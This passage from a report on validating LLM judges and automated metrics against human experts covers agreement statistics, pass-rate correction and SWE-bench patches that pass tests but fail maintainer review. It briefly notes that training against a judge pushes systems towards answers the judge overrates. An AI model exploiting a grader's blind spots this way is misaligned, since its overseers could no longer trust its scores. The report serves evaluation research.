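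The difference was larger in *Conversational Gold* (Abbasiantaeb, Lupart and colleagues, 2025), where a language model and NIST assessors extracted nuggets from the same passages for another TREC task. The model produced 6,680 nuggets and the assessors produced 2,279. However, the model's nuggets averaged 14 words and the assessors' 32, so the model mostly cut the text into smaller pieces and extracted only about 24% more of it. This still affects scores, because a fact split into three nuggets counts three times.

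Pradeep, Campos and colleagues conclude that the fully automatic version can replace manual evaluation for ranking systems, but is "inadequate for fine-grained debugging of individual answers". The figures support both conclusions. For the filter assistant, they are a reason to have an expert decide the list of needed facts once for each test question and let a language model check every answer against it. Even a τ of 0.662 leaves about one pair in six in the wrong order, so a developer should still read individual answers before acting on their scores.

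The 0.887 may slightly overstate the agreement, because the assessors started from GPT-4o's own draft of each list. On the 20 questions where they wrote the list themselves, the system-level τ was only 0.727. Having fewer questions accounts for some of the drop, since τ was 0.826 on a 20-question subset with edited lists. The remaining gap of about 0.1 could come from the draft's influence on the assessors or from differences between the questions.

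### Comparing like with like

Machine translation researchers have tested metrics against human ratings for many years. Much of what they have learned is about how to calculate agreement, including whether to compare outputs only with other outputs for the same input.

de Gibert and de Gibert (2026), in *Open Machine Translation for Esperanto*, took 100 sentences in each direction between Spanish and Esperanto and had one annotator per direction pick the best and worst of three translations. They then computed τ in two ways for each metric: separately for each sentence and averaged, or pooled over all the translations. For translations into Spanish, the results were as follows, leaving out the signs, since some metrics give better translations lower scores.

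| Metric | τ within sentences | τ pooled | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.361 | 0.123 | 66.8% |
| COMET (learned from human ratings) | 0.422 | 0.177 | 71.1% |
| MetricX (learned from human ratings) | 0.415 | 0.200 | 70.8% |

COMET narrowly agrees best with the annotators when comparing translations of the same sentence, and MetricX agrees best when translations of all sentences are pooled. The pooled figure makes little sense here, because the annotators only ranked translations of the same sentence. The best translation of a hard sentence may be worse than the worst translation of an easy one, and these rankings can't show that.

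When ratings share a common scale, pooling them across inputs is legitimate, but a metric can then score higher because it tracks which inputs are hard. Tracking difficulty helps when looking for the worst answers in a large collection, but not when choosing between two answers to the same question.

### Ties

Experts who rate answers from 1 to 5 give many of them the same score, while a metric that produces decimals almost never does. The simple formula for τ counts a tied pair as neither agreement nor disagreement, which pulls the result towards 0. A common variant, τ-b, reduces the denominator to allow for ties, but it still doesn't count it as agreement when the metric and the experts both score two answers as equal.

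The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) runs a yearly comparison of metrics, known as a shared task. Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, used a method from 2023 called tie calibration. It treats two metric scores as tied if they differ by less than a threshold, and chooses the threshold that gives the highest accuracy, which is the share of pairs where the metric matches the human verdict of better, worse or tied.

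Suppose experts score four answers 3, 3, 4 and 5, and a metric scores them 0.61, 0.62, 0.70 and 0.90. Without a threshold, the metric is right on five of the six pairs and wrong on the tied pair. With a threshold of 0.05, below which differences count as ties, it is right on all six. With a threshold of 0.10, it is right on only four, because it also ties the third answer with each of the first two.

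Ties were common in the 2025 data. The organisers included a dummy metric that uses only the text to be translated, so it gives every translation of that text the same score and is correct only when the human scores tie. Its average accuracy was 0.193, which implies that the human scores tied in about a fifth of the pairs.

### Outliers

One very bad system can produce a high Pearson correlation by itself. Suppose experts score five decent systems 70, 71, 72, 73 and 74, and a metric scores them 52, 55, 53, 51 and 54. Both r and τ are 0, so the metric is useless for choosing among them. Adding a broken system that the experts score 20 and the metric scores 10 raises r to 0.99 but τ only to 0.33. Lavie and colleagues cite a 2020 paper on this effect in translation and rely on rank-based measures. It also makes sense to compute the coefficient with and without any extreme system, as Hwang and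 colleagues did when they left out Elicit.

Extreme outputs still matter, and detecting them may be the metric's main purpose. Some systems in the 2025 task produced the wrong language, dialect or script, such as Serbian in Latin letters when the task required Cyrillic. Lavie and colleagues tested how well each metric identified catastrophic translations, which they defined as those a human annotator scored below 10 out of 100. For English to Serbian, a second annotator reached an F1 of 86% and GPT-4.1 reached 74%. YiSi-1, which compares a translation with a reference using word vectors, reached only 47%, although it had the best item-level agreement overall.

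In the same test, the dummy metric had a high F1 of 76% on translations into Egyptian Arabic without examining any of them, and several language models did no better. Calling every translation catastrophic would produce that score if about 61% of them were catastrophic.

### Outputs of similar quality

Hwang and colleagues' benchmark agreed with experts less often when two systems were similar in quality. This can happen even if the metric makes errors of the same size as before. If the experts' scores are free of error and the metric's errors are unrelated to quality:

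r = spread of true quality / √(spread of true quality² + spread of the metric's errors²)

If quality has a standard deviation of 2 points and the errors have a standard deviation of 1, then r = 0.89. If the evaluator keeps only good answers and the standard deviation of quality falls to 0.5, r falls to 0.45.

Translation metrics show this problem to different degrees. *In the Blind* (2026) reports the correlation between three metrics and human scores, using only the translation of each paragraph that people had rated best. The correlation was 0.495 for MetricX, 0.166 for xCOMET and 0.071 for CometKiwi. Over all translations from 37 systems, the correlations for individual language pairs ranged from 0.17 to 0.55 across the three metrics. An evaluator should therefore test a metric on outputs that are as close in quality as the ones it will have to rank.

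A statistically significant difference in a metric's scores may not be good evidence that people would prefer the same system. Lavie and colleagues estimated that a lead of 0.87 BLEU points (on a scale of 0 to 100) is enough for 80% confidence that the difference in BLEU is statistically significant, but that it takes a lead of 3.0 points to be equally confident that human annotators would also rate that system significantly higher.

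### The latest results in machine translation

At the system level, recent shared tasks have used soft pairwise accuracy. For each pair of systems, it compares how confident we can be that one is better based on the human scores with how confident we can be based on the metric's scores. If the human scores show a clear winner and the metric's scores barely separate the two, the metric gets only partial credit. If neither set of scores shows a clear winner, the metric gets nearly full credit, even if the two sets slightly favor different systems.

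*Hy-MT3* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Chinese company Tencent on its translation models, contains the results for 2026. The table shows some of them alongside the 2025 results.

| Grader | 2025, systems | 2025, single translations | 2026, systems | 2026, single translations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM judge (GPT-4.1 in 2025, Gemini 3.6 Flash in 2026) | 0.849 | 0.489 | 0.924 | 0.736 |
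| chrF (overlap of letter sequences) | 0.789 | 0.554 | 0.890 | 0.601 |
| BERTScore | 0.770 | 0.553 | 0.858 | 0.496 |
| COMET (2022 version) | 0.709 | 0.539 | 0.862 | 0.610 |

In 2025, GPT-4.1 ranked first at the system level but eighteenth on single translations, behind even BLEU. YiSi-1 ranked fourth at the system level and first on single translations. Lavie and colleagues found this surprising and could not fully explain it, though they mention that the texts were longer and harder than in earlier years and covered more languages. GPT-4.1 also worked without the reference translations that the overlap metrics used.

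By 2026, language models were ahead at both levels. Newer models are probably part of the reason, but the organisers had also changed the measure for single translations, so its values for the two years are not comparable. They used accuracy with tie calibration in 2025 and switched to Pairwise Difference Pearson in 2026. *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (DiIanni and Deutsch, 2025) introduced the newer measure, which takes every pair of translations of the same text, finds the difference between their human scores and the difference between their metric scores, and computes Pearson's r between the two sets of differences.

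The older measure penalizes a judge as much for reversing two nearly equal translations as for preferring a disastrous translation to a perfect one, while the newer measure penalizes the larger mistake far more. A judge that detects serious errors but orders similar translations almost at random would therefore score higher in 2026 without having improved. Scoring the 2025 judges with the newer measure would show how much of the change comes from the judges rather than the switch in measure.

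## How much agreement is enough

How much agreement a metric needs depends on what the evaluator does with its scores. Suppose an LLM judge passes 95% of the filter assistant's answers that experts rated good (its sensitivity, s = 0.95) and fails 70% of those they rated bad (its specificity, c = 0.70). On 1,000 answers, half of them good, the judge agrees with the experts 82.5% of the time, and κ is 0.65. The table shows how the judge would perform in four uses.

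| Use | Result with this judge | What the use requires |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking systems | Systems with true pass rates of 50% and 45% score 62.5% and 59.3%, so the order is right | Error rates that are the same for every system |
| Estimating a pass rate | 62.5% instead of 50% | Good estimates of s and c, to correct the result |
| Filtering single answers | 150 of the 625 answers it passes are bad | A low rate of whichever error does more harm |
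| Training a system against the metric | Training rewards 30% of the bad answers | Correct verdicts on single answers, including the unusual ones that training produces |

Judge errors matter least when the judge is used to rank systems. As long as s and c are the same for both systems, the errors shrink the gap between them (here from 5 points to 3.25) but don't reverse it. For example, *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German law, reports that swapping the judge changed the scores of 12 systems but preserved their order.

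Other judges do change the order. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) compared five judges' rankings of nine systems with a ranking from human votes, using about 4,000 comparisons per judge. Kendall's τ was 0.889 for two judges, 0.667 for another two and 0.167 for the last. If there were no ties, these judges put 2, 6 and 15 of the 36 pairs of systems in the wrong order, respectively. Two cheap models agreed with the voters better than two larger ones from Anthropic, so price is a poor guide to agreement. The rankings alone could not show whether a judge's errors were random or favoured certain systems. More data would not correct such favouritism.

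A metric may rank two systems correctly but get the size of the difference between them wrong. In *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026), a judge and a human rater both preferred the refined version of a program in at least 18 of 20 pairs, but the gap between the two versions was 2.8 times as large in the judge's ratings as in the human's. With only one human rater, the study can't establish which of them was wrong. Someone deciding whether an improvement is worth its cost would need to know which gap to trust.

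Filtering is much more demanding. With this judge, 24% of the answers that reach customers are bad. To reduce that to 1% at the same sensitivity, specificity would have to rise from 0.70 to about 0.99. If 90% of the assistant's answers were good before filtering, about 3% of the answers the same judge let through would be bad (30 of 885), which may be acceptable for water filters.

The type of error also matters. In *UDHRBench* (2026), a human rights benchmark, three judges missed violations more often than they wrongly flagged acceptable responses, while ChatGPT did the opposite. One of the three, Fanar, also disproportionately refused to judge responses that contained violations. An agreement figure that leaves out refusals would not show this.

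According to *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026), when a judge is used for training, the reliability of its single judgements is as important as overall agreement. High agreement before training is not enough, because training pushes a system towards answers the judge overrates. The evaluator has to keep checking new outputs with experts.

### Correcting a pass rate

If the evaluator knows s and c, a biased pass rate is easy to correct. Let p be the true share of good answers and q the share that the judge passes. The judge passes two groups of answers:

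- good answers: s·p
- bad answers: (1 − c)(1 − p)

So q = s·p + (1 − c)(1 − p). Collecting the terms in p gives q = (s + c − 1)p + (1 − c), and therefore:

p = (q + c − 1) / (s + c − 1)

With s = 0.95, c = 0.70 and p = 0.50, the judge passes 0.475 + 0.15 = 0.625 of the answers. The correction gives (0.625 + 0.70 − 1) / 0.65 = 0.50, which is the true rate. Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for LLM judges and adds a confidence interval.

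The evaluator has to estimate s and c from answers that both the experts and the judge have graded. The denominator, s + c − 1, is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to quality. Dividing by J magnifies every error in the estimates, by about 1.5 times when J is 0.65 and ten times when it is 0.1.

This can make the judge a waste of effort. Suppose experts grade 100 good and 100 bad answers to estimate s and c, and the judge then grades an unlimited number of others. Lee and colleagues' variance formula then gives a corrected pass rate of 50% an uncertainty of about 7.7 points either way. If the experts had instead graded 200 randomly chosen answers and the evaluator had ignored the judge, the uncertainty would have been 6.9 points.

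Lee and colleagues worked out when the corrected judge is better. A judge that is equally accurate on good and bad answers needs at least 85% accuracy, even when the true pass rate is 50%, the most favourable case. At 90% accuracy, the corrected judge is better for true pass rates between about 17% and 83%. None of the seven judges tested on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two answers, met the condition, although GPT-4.1 mini did on another benchmark, AlpacaEval. Lee and colleagues treated each user's vote as correct, so some of the judges' apparent errors on Chatbot Arena may be errors by the voters.

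### When the correction makes things worse

The correction is risky for comparing systems, because the judge may miss a larger share of one system's mistakes than of another's. Suppose system A is the one above, with p = 0.50 and c = 0.70. System B is slightly worse, with p = 0.45, but its bad answers are more convincing, so the judge catches only half of them (c = 0.50).

| | True pass rate | Judge's pass rate | Corrected with A's error rates |
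|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0.50 | 0.625 | 0.50 |
| System B | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.62 |

The judge scores B almost 8 points higher than A, and correcting both systems' scores with A's error rates widens the gap to 12. Ranking the systems correctly would require estimating c from B's own answers.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found such a reversal in real data. Two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with known answers. Gemma was 4.8 points better, but the raw verdicts of one judge, Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points behind, and correction with shared error rates put it 33 points behind. The judge's J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and 0.09 on Gemma's. Using the formula with separate error rates for each model gave an interval from 64 points behind to 53 ahead, which was too wide to show which model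 was better.

That difference in J was a clear warning, but there isn't always one. On mathematics questions, the two models were practically level and the data were consistent with both having the same J, yet correction with shared error rates still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. Fiedler therefore asks evaluators to report s, c and J for each system, and to make weaker claims when J is low or differs between systems.

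### Combining a few human ratings with many metric scores

The methods that did best in Fiedler's tests use prediction-powered inference, which starts from human ratings of each system's answers and uses the judge only to make the estimate more precise. They put Gemma ahead in biology, although they exaggerated its lead. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, apply the idea to comparing translation systems and call it prediction-powered evaluation. People rate both systems' outputs for a random sample of inputs, and the metric scores those outputs and many more. The estimated difference between the systems is:

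human difference on the rated inputs + λ × (metric difference on the unrated inputs − metric difference on the rated inputs)

Suppose experts score two assistants' answers to 100 questions, and assistant A leads by 4 points. The metric puts A's lead at 6 points on those questions but only 4 on 1,000 others. The 100 questions apparently suited A, so the lead from the expert scores should be adjusted down. With λ = 0.5, the estimate is 4 + 0.5 × (4 − 6) = 3 points. If the metric always overstates A's lead by the same amount, subtracting one metric lead from the other removes that bias.

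The number λ sets how much the metric counts, and the evaluator estimates its best value from the rated inputs. If the metric is useless, λ should be near 0, so the result depends almost entirely on the human ratings. When there are many more unrated inputs than rated ones, the share of human ratings saved is about r², where r is the correlation between human and metric differences on the same input. A correlation of 0.3 saves about 9% of the ratings, 0.6 saves 36% and 0.9 saves 81%. This method needs no minimum level of agreement, because a weaker metric only saves fewer ratings.

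Gao and colleagues tested the method on six translation datasets by repeatedly drawing 20 to 200 rated inputs and 800 unrated ones. The 95% confidence intervals from the language-model metric GEMBA alone contained the true difference only about 30% of the time. Adding the human ratings brought this close to 95%, and the intervals were still narrower than those from human ratings alone. Even with BLEU in place of GEMBA, they were slightly narrower. With few ratings, the standard significance test can too often detect differences that don't exist, so Gao and colleagues offer a permutation test as a safer alternative. They have not tested the method outside translation.

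The rated inputs must be a random sample of the ones the evaluator cares about. Lee and colleagues show that prediction-powered inference becomes biased if the share of good answers differs between the rated set and the test set. The pass-rate correction remains unbiased in that case, provided s and c stay the same. A company with an old set of graded answers may therefore prefer the correction for tracking one system. When comparing two systems, it is safer to collect fresh ratings of both.

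### Comparing a judge with human raters

No formula can correct a single verdict, so a filter needs a judge whose individual verdicts are good enough. An obvious standard is the person who would otherwise do the grading. A fixed threshold can't replace this comparison, because people agree much more on some tasks than on others. In *Judge's Verdict* (2025), 36 of 54 judges had a correlation of at least 0.80 with human scores, but only 27 of those also agreed with human annotators about as much as the annotators agreed with each other, which was an average κ of 0.80. On a task where experts barely agree, no judge could get near a κ of 0.80 with them.

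Researchers often compare a judge's agreement with a pooled label to the agreement between individual raters. This is unfair to the human raters, because a pooled label is easier to match than one person's ratings. Suppose six raters' scores each contain as much random error as real variation in quality. Two raters will then correlate at 0.50, while a judge with the same amount of error will correlate at 0.65 with the average of the six and look better than a human. Comparing one rater's scores with the average of the other five also gives a correlation of about 0.65.

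He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, used this held-out-human baseline to re-examine three software benchmarks. They compared each rater in turn with the median of the others, and the judge with the median of all raters. The benchmarks contain 1,163 code summaries with three ratings each, 400 commit messages (programmers' notes on what they changed and why) with six ratings each, and 124 pieces of code that nine students rated for readability. For each benchmark, they used the judge that the original study had found best. The table gives Krippendorff's α for five of the nine comparisons.

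| What the raters judged | Humans with each other | Judge with pooled label | Held-out human with pooled label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content of summaries, Java code | 0.81 | 0.58 | 0.84 |
| Content of summaries, Python code | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| Whether commit messages state what changed | 0.57 | 0.41 | 0.65 |
| Whether commit messages explain why | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Readability of code | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.40 |

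In the last two rows, the judge looks better than people under the usual comparison but worse under the fairer one. The judge fell below the held-out human in all nine comparisons, although the difference was small for "explaining why" and not statistically significant for readability.

Judges can still appear to beat people on the items where raters disagree most. Choosing items because certain raters disagreed guarantees that those raters will have low agreement. For 200 commit messages whose ratings for "why" differed by at least two points, GPT-4's agreement with the pooled label was 0.63, against 0.40 among the raters. The held-out baseline was 0.57, not significantly lower than GPT-4's score. On disputed code summaries, GPT-4-turbo kept a large lead of 0.43 even over the held-out human. But when He and colleagues put a human in the judge's place and selected summaries on which the other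 two raters disagreed, that human appeared to lead by 0.48 for Java and 0.39 for Python, more than GPT-4-turbo's leads of 0.26 and 0.30 on the same summaries.

He and colleagues also ran three newer models, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5. All three scored significantly below the held-out human in all nine comparisons, and they did not consistently improve on the older judges. They scored 0.60 to 0.64 on whether a message explains why, against GPT-4's 0.75, and 0.45 to 0.54 on whether it states what changed, against 0.41. Two methods that combine several ratings from a smaller model, GPT-5.4 mini, scored above the baseline on readability (0.52 and 0.46), though not significantly, and well below it on most other criteria.

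The results show that a team can't assume, without checking, that a newer model will match its own raters, but they don't show that newer models understand code less well than GPT-4. The researchers reused the older studies' prompts word for word, and some of the shortfall may come from the newer models being stricter, which lowers α even if they rank the outputs correctly. The newer models may also detect faults that the raters missed.

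### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turned the comparison with held-out humans into a test with a yes-or-no result:

1. At least three people label the same 50 to 100 items, and so does the judge.
2. The evaluator sets one person aside and checks, for each item, whether that person or the judge is closer to the remaining people's labels. A tie counts for both.
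3. A significance test checks whether the judge's share of wins and ties is higher than the person's share minus a margin, ε. The margin allows for the judge being cheaper.
4. The evaluator repeats this for each person and adjusts for having run several tests.
5. The judge passes the whole test if it passes against at least half of the people.

The choice of ε can decide whether the judge passes. Suppose that, on 100 items, the judge is closer on 18, the person is closer on 22 and they tie on 60. Counting ties for both, the judge's share is 0.78 and the person's is 0.82. The judge clearly passes against this person with ε = 0.2 (p < 0.01) but fails with ε = 0.1 (p ≈ 0.17). Calderon and colleagues used 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers, because experts cost more. That makes sense for saving money, but it gives the judge the most leeway where expertise matters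 most. An evaluator of medical answers should probably choose a smaller ε.

Six models were tested on ten datasets, and with some way of prompting, at least one model passed on nine of them. Results also varied within datasets. On images of skin lesions, all the models tested passed for colour features but did poorly on shape features such as asymmetry, so an evaluator should test each quality separately. A failure may also just mean there were too few items. A judge in *BenGER* failed against five reviewers, but was tested on only 15 answers.

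*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes the original test's requirement that the same people label every item. It repeatedly draws three human labels per item, replaces one with the judge's, and measures agreement among the three before and after. The judge passes if the evaluator can be confident that the replacement doesn't increase disagreement by more than 10%. Across 18 models and 20 datasets, judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations (35%) with the default prompt, and in 95 (47%) with the best of up to five prompting methods for each combination. The higher figure is probably slightly inflated, because several attempts on the same items give a judge more chances to pass by luck.

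Omar and colleagues could check the test's results against accuracy on one dataset of photos with known labels. Of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average annotator, eight passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. But when people hardly agree, even random labels can pass, because replacing one noisy label with another changes little. Omar and colleagues advise against using the test when human agreement is below 0.2.

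A judge that passes can stand in for one more annotator from the same pool. If the filter assistant's answers need a specialist's approval, a judge that only matches a crowd worker is not enough.

### How many answers to check

Agreement of 80% on 100 answers has a 95% margin of error of about 8 points, since 1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.078. Halving the margin takes four times as many answers, so it is about 4 points with 400 answers and 2 points with 1,600. A hundred answers are enough to reject a poor judge, but not to choose between judges with 80% and 84% agreement. Several answers to the same question provide less information than the same number of answers to different questions, because the judge is likely to repeat its mistakes.

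The number of bad answers often limits how precisely the evaluator can estimate the judge's specificity, which is the share of bad answers it catches. If only 10 of the 100 answers are bad and the judge catches 7, its specificity could plausibly be anywhere from 40% to 89%. The evaluator can add bad answers from a weaker system, but the judge may find those easier to catch than the assistant's own mistakes, so it is safer to have experts grade more of the assistant's answers.

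A judge used as a filter that must let through very few bad answers needs the most evidence. If it catches all of 100 bad answers, its true miss rate could still be 3%. To show with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 1%, it would have to catch all of about 300.

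## What a disagreement between metric and experts shows

Suppose an evaluator has checked enough answers to be sure that a metric and the experts often disagree. To conclude that the metric is unfit for its purpose, the evaluator needs four premises:

1. The experts applied the stated success criterion.
2. The gap between the metric and the experts is larger than the experts' own inconsistency would produce.
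3. The sample resembles the outputs that the metric will have to score.
4. The gap would change the decision that depends on the scores.

If any of these is false, the disagreement may be real and the metric may still be good enough. Software is a good field for examining them because it has a popular metric and experts whose verdicts have consequences. The metric is a set of automated tests run on a patch, which is a proposed change to the code. The experts are maintainers, who decide whether to merge a patch into their project.

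### The premises applied to AI-written code

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, published a small early comparison in its August 2025 *Research Update*. Claude 3.7 Sonnet worked on 18 issues from two large open-source projects and passed the tests that came with the human developers' own solutions 38% of the time. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of its patches, including four that had passed every test, and found none ready to merge.

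The same organisation followed this with a larger study in March 2026, using SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 problems from 12 open-source projects. A model gets a problem description and the code as it was before the fix, and its patch has to pass tests that the model never sees. Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 patches by five models without being told who or what had written each one. Most of the patches had passed the tests. On average, the merge rate was about 24 percentage points below the test pass rate, after an adjustment for the maintainers' inconsistency.

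The maintainers and the benchmark applied slightly different criteria. The tests are meant to check whether a patch solves the reported problem, while the maintainers decided whether they would merge it. If a maintainer rejects a working patch because it is hard to read, that is evidence against the tests only if someone uses them to predict merging. An evaluator can identify such cases by asking for a reason with every rejection, as the March study did. The main reasons were that the patch didn't solve the problem, that it broke other code, or that its code quality was too low. Only the first two are evidence against the tests by the benchmark's own criterion. Because the researchers had not properly prompted the models to write tests, they told the maintainers to ignore missing ones.

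To measure inconsistency, the March study included 47 patches by human developers that the projects had merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. The study therefore divided each model's merge rate by 0.68, so a merge rate of 34% would become 50%. Without this adjustment, the gap was 35 points. Together, the adjusted and unadjusted gaps imply that the models passed the tests about 58% of the time and that maintainers would have merged about 23% of their patches, or 33% after the adjustment.

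The 68% comes from 47 patches, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%, which would put the gap between about 16 and 29 points. For inconsistency to explain the whole gap, maintainers would have to accept only about 39% of good patches. Some may have recognised the human patches, which would make the maintainers look more consistent than they are and the gap larger than it is. Even so, the second premise is well supported. The gap before any adjustment was still about 24 points under a more lenient standard, which counted any patch that a maintainer considered at least 80% of the way to being mergeable.

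The third premise is weaker. The 95 problems were about as hard for the models as the benchmark as a whole, so the result probably holds for the rest of SWE-bench Verified. But someone choosing a coding tool in late 2026 wants to know about current models, and the newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. The models also had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor can usually revise a patch after a maintainer comments on it. METR adds that large, mature projects have very high standards for documentation and formatting, which many other projects don't share. A company that wants to know the size of the gap in its own work can have its engineers review a few dozen patches from the model it plans to use, with as many rounds of comments as they would normally give.

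Whether the fourth premise holds depends on the decision, and an evaluator can check it by making the decision twice, once with the metric's scores and once with the experts'. If the purpose is to rank models, a gap of 24 points doesn't change the ranking as long as it is the same for every model. The gap may have varied in the March study, since GPT-5 had substantially more trouble with code quality than the Anthropic models did. If the purpose is to estimate how much work a model can take over, the gap matters a lot. Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded half the time on problems that take a person about 50 minutes when judged by the tests, but about 8 minutes when judged by the maintainers. The researchers warn that these estimates are rough and that only the direction and large size of the difference are reliable.

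The disagreement shows only that the tests are unfit for estimating what share of real problems a model can resolve to a maintainer's satisfaction in one attempt. The researchers do not claim that the models were incapable of writing mergeable code, and they expect better prompting to remove many of the faults.

### Finding the cause of each disagreement

Comparing the metric's average with the experts' can hide mistakes, because false accepts and false rejects cancel out. A metric that makes 50 of each will have exactly the same pass rate as the experts. The evaluator should therefore first sort the disagreements into false accepts and false rejects, then read a random sample of each. Whoever reads the samples needs the test item, the output, the metric's detailed result and the expert's reason, and should preferably have no stake in the metric.

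False accepts suggest that the metric omits part of the criterion, and false rejects suggest that it includes a requirement the criterion doesn't. But three other causes can produce either kind of disagreement. The table gives examples for the assistant that answers questions about water filters.

| Cause | Possible false accept | Possible false reject | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The metric's rule | It has no item for advice that undermines the instruction | It requires a part number that the customer doesn't need | Compare each requirement with the wording of the criterion |
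| Faulty test item | The reference answer gives the wrong interval, and the assistant repeats it | The question doesn't mention which filter the customer has, but the reference assumes one | Ask another expert to answer the question from its text alone |
| Grader bug | The program passes an empty answer | The program reads only the first line | Run answers of known quality through the grader |
| Expert error | The expert misremembers the interval and rejects a correct answer | The expert overlooks a wrong interval | Consult the manual, or a second expert who has seen neither verdict |

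Bugs and faulty items are the best explanations to check first, because a single one can cause many disagreements and checking for them takes little work. People also tend to overlook them. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) describes a benchmark in which coding agents revive old software. Its creators found 28 defects in their own graders and other benchmark files, of which 24 led to false rejects and 2 to false accepts. In all but one case, they had first blamed the model.

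In an invented example, experts and a metric judge 200 of the filter assistant's answers and disagree on 40, with 10 false accepts and 30 false rejects. The evaluator reads all 40 and finds the following.

| Cause | False accepts | False rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Two questions didn't mention which filter the customer had | 0 | 12 |
| The word counter included a legal notice added to every answer | 0 | 8 |
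| The expert made a mistake | 2 | 2 |
| The checklist has no item for advice that undermines the instruction | 8 | 0 |
| The checklist requires a part number | 0 | 8 |

The metric's rule caused only 16 of the 40 disagreements, or 8% of all answers. Both of its faults are easy to fix by changing one item on the checklist. Someone who looked only at the 80% agreement might have discarded the metric and kept the two bad questions, which would have caused problems for its replacement.

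But the evaluator should not report agreement as 92%, because nobody has reread the 160 answers on which the experts and the metric agreed, and some of those verdicts may also be wrong. Correcting only the labels that count against the metric will always raise its measured agreement. A fair test of the repaired metric needs new answers.

### Patches that pass the tests but fail review

In the March study, maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed the tests, even after the adjustment for inconsistency. Their reasons for rejection changed from model to model, so the models improved in different ways, which the test scores alone could not have shown. From Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the pass rate rose a lot, but maintainers also found more patches that passed without solving the problem. Claude Opus 4 improved mainly because patches that would have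 failed the tests now passed, with code quality as their only fault. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on code quality.

METR's earlier study lists the problems with the four patches that passed every test. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had problems with formatting or similar rules, and two had other quality problems. Only one failed to do what the issue asked. The reviewers estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make each patch mergeable, about a third of the time the original developers had needed for an issue. A patch that fails review can therefore still save a good deal of work, but four patches and rough estimates of repair time are very weak evidence of how much.

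False accepts are much rarer when the standard is the task's own requirements. *TestJack* (2026), which presents an automated method for auditing coding benchmarks, found violations of those requirements in 61 of 805 passing solutions on SWE-bench Verified (7.6%). The March study's figure was roughly half. It used different models and reviewers, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, but the difference is so large that the choice of criterion probably accounts for much of it. The tests seem to cover most of what the issue asks for, but much less of what a maintainer would require before merging.

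Tests can also fail to check what they are meant to check. On SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark with longer tasks, the same method found violations in 219 of 751 passing solutions (29.2%).

### Correct patches that the tests reject

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having three software engineers review each of 1,699 problems and keeping 500 without serious faults. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), published in February, reports that many faults had survived. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems, and OpenAI concluded that 59.4% had serious faults:

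- In 35.5%, the tests enforced details of one particular solution. One test imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the problem description never mentioned, so a working patch that used another name failed.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for things the description had not asked for. One problem came from a human patch that fixed three bugs, and the tests covered all three, but the description mentioned only one.
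- The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

The March study seems to contradict this. Its maintainers also reviewed 31 patches, covering 27 problems, that had failed the tests. They found only one problem (3.7%) where the tests had rejected a valid patch.

Part of the difference comes from how OpenAI selected its 138 problems, which were the ones its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. Problems with unfair tests are hard to pass, so they are overrepresented among these failures. The 59.4% is therefore a poor estimate of the rate across the whole benchmark. If none of the other 362 problems has a similar fault, 82 problems are faulty, or 16% of the benchmark.

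The 3.7% is not a good estimate either. With 27 problems, the true share could be anywhere from almost zero to about 19%, and the researchers had not chosen the patches at random. The two figures also measure different things, because OpenAI's engineers asked whether the tests could reject a correct solution, while the maintainers judged whether the tests had wrongly rejected a given patch. A patch can fail an unfair test and also be wrong. The maintainers also looked for patches they would merge, so a patch that fixed the bug in ugly code would not have counted as a false reject.

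The question matters for the March study's main result because the researchers assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. If the tests reject many good patches, the true gap is smaller than 24 points. But based on the averages implied by the study, the gap would disappear only if maintainers merged patches that failed the tests about as often as patches that passed.

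In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) looked for unfair tests in the whole benchmark. They point out that false rejects are harder to prove than false accepts, because a wrong patch that passes shows that a test is too weak, but a patch that fails may simply be wrong. They therefore gave two LLM judges the problem description and the tests, and asked whether every reasonable correct solution would pass. In one problem, a date-selection widget crashes when someone enters an enormous year. The description requires only that the widget stop crashing, but the test requires it to return the exact text "0-0-0".

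The judges flagged 117 of the 500 problems (23%). Aggarwal and Hu had set aside other problems for validation. Of these, the judges flagged 89% of those that earlier human audits had found unfair and 4% of those known to be fine. The validation problems were clear cases, so the judges may do worse on borderline ones.

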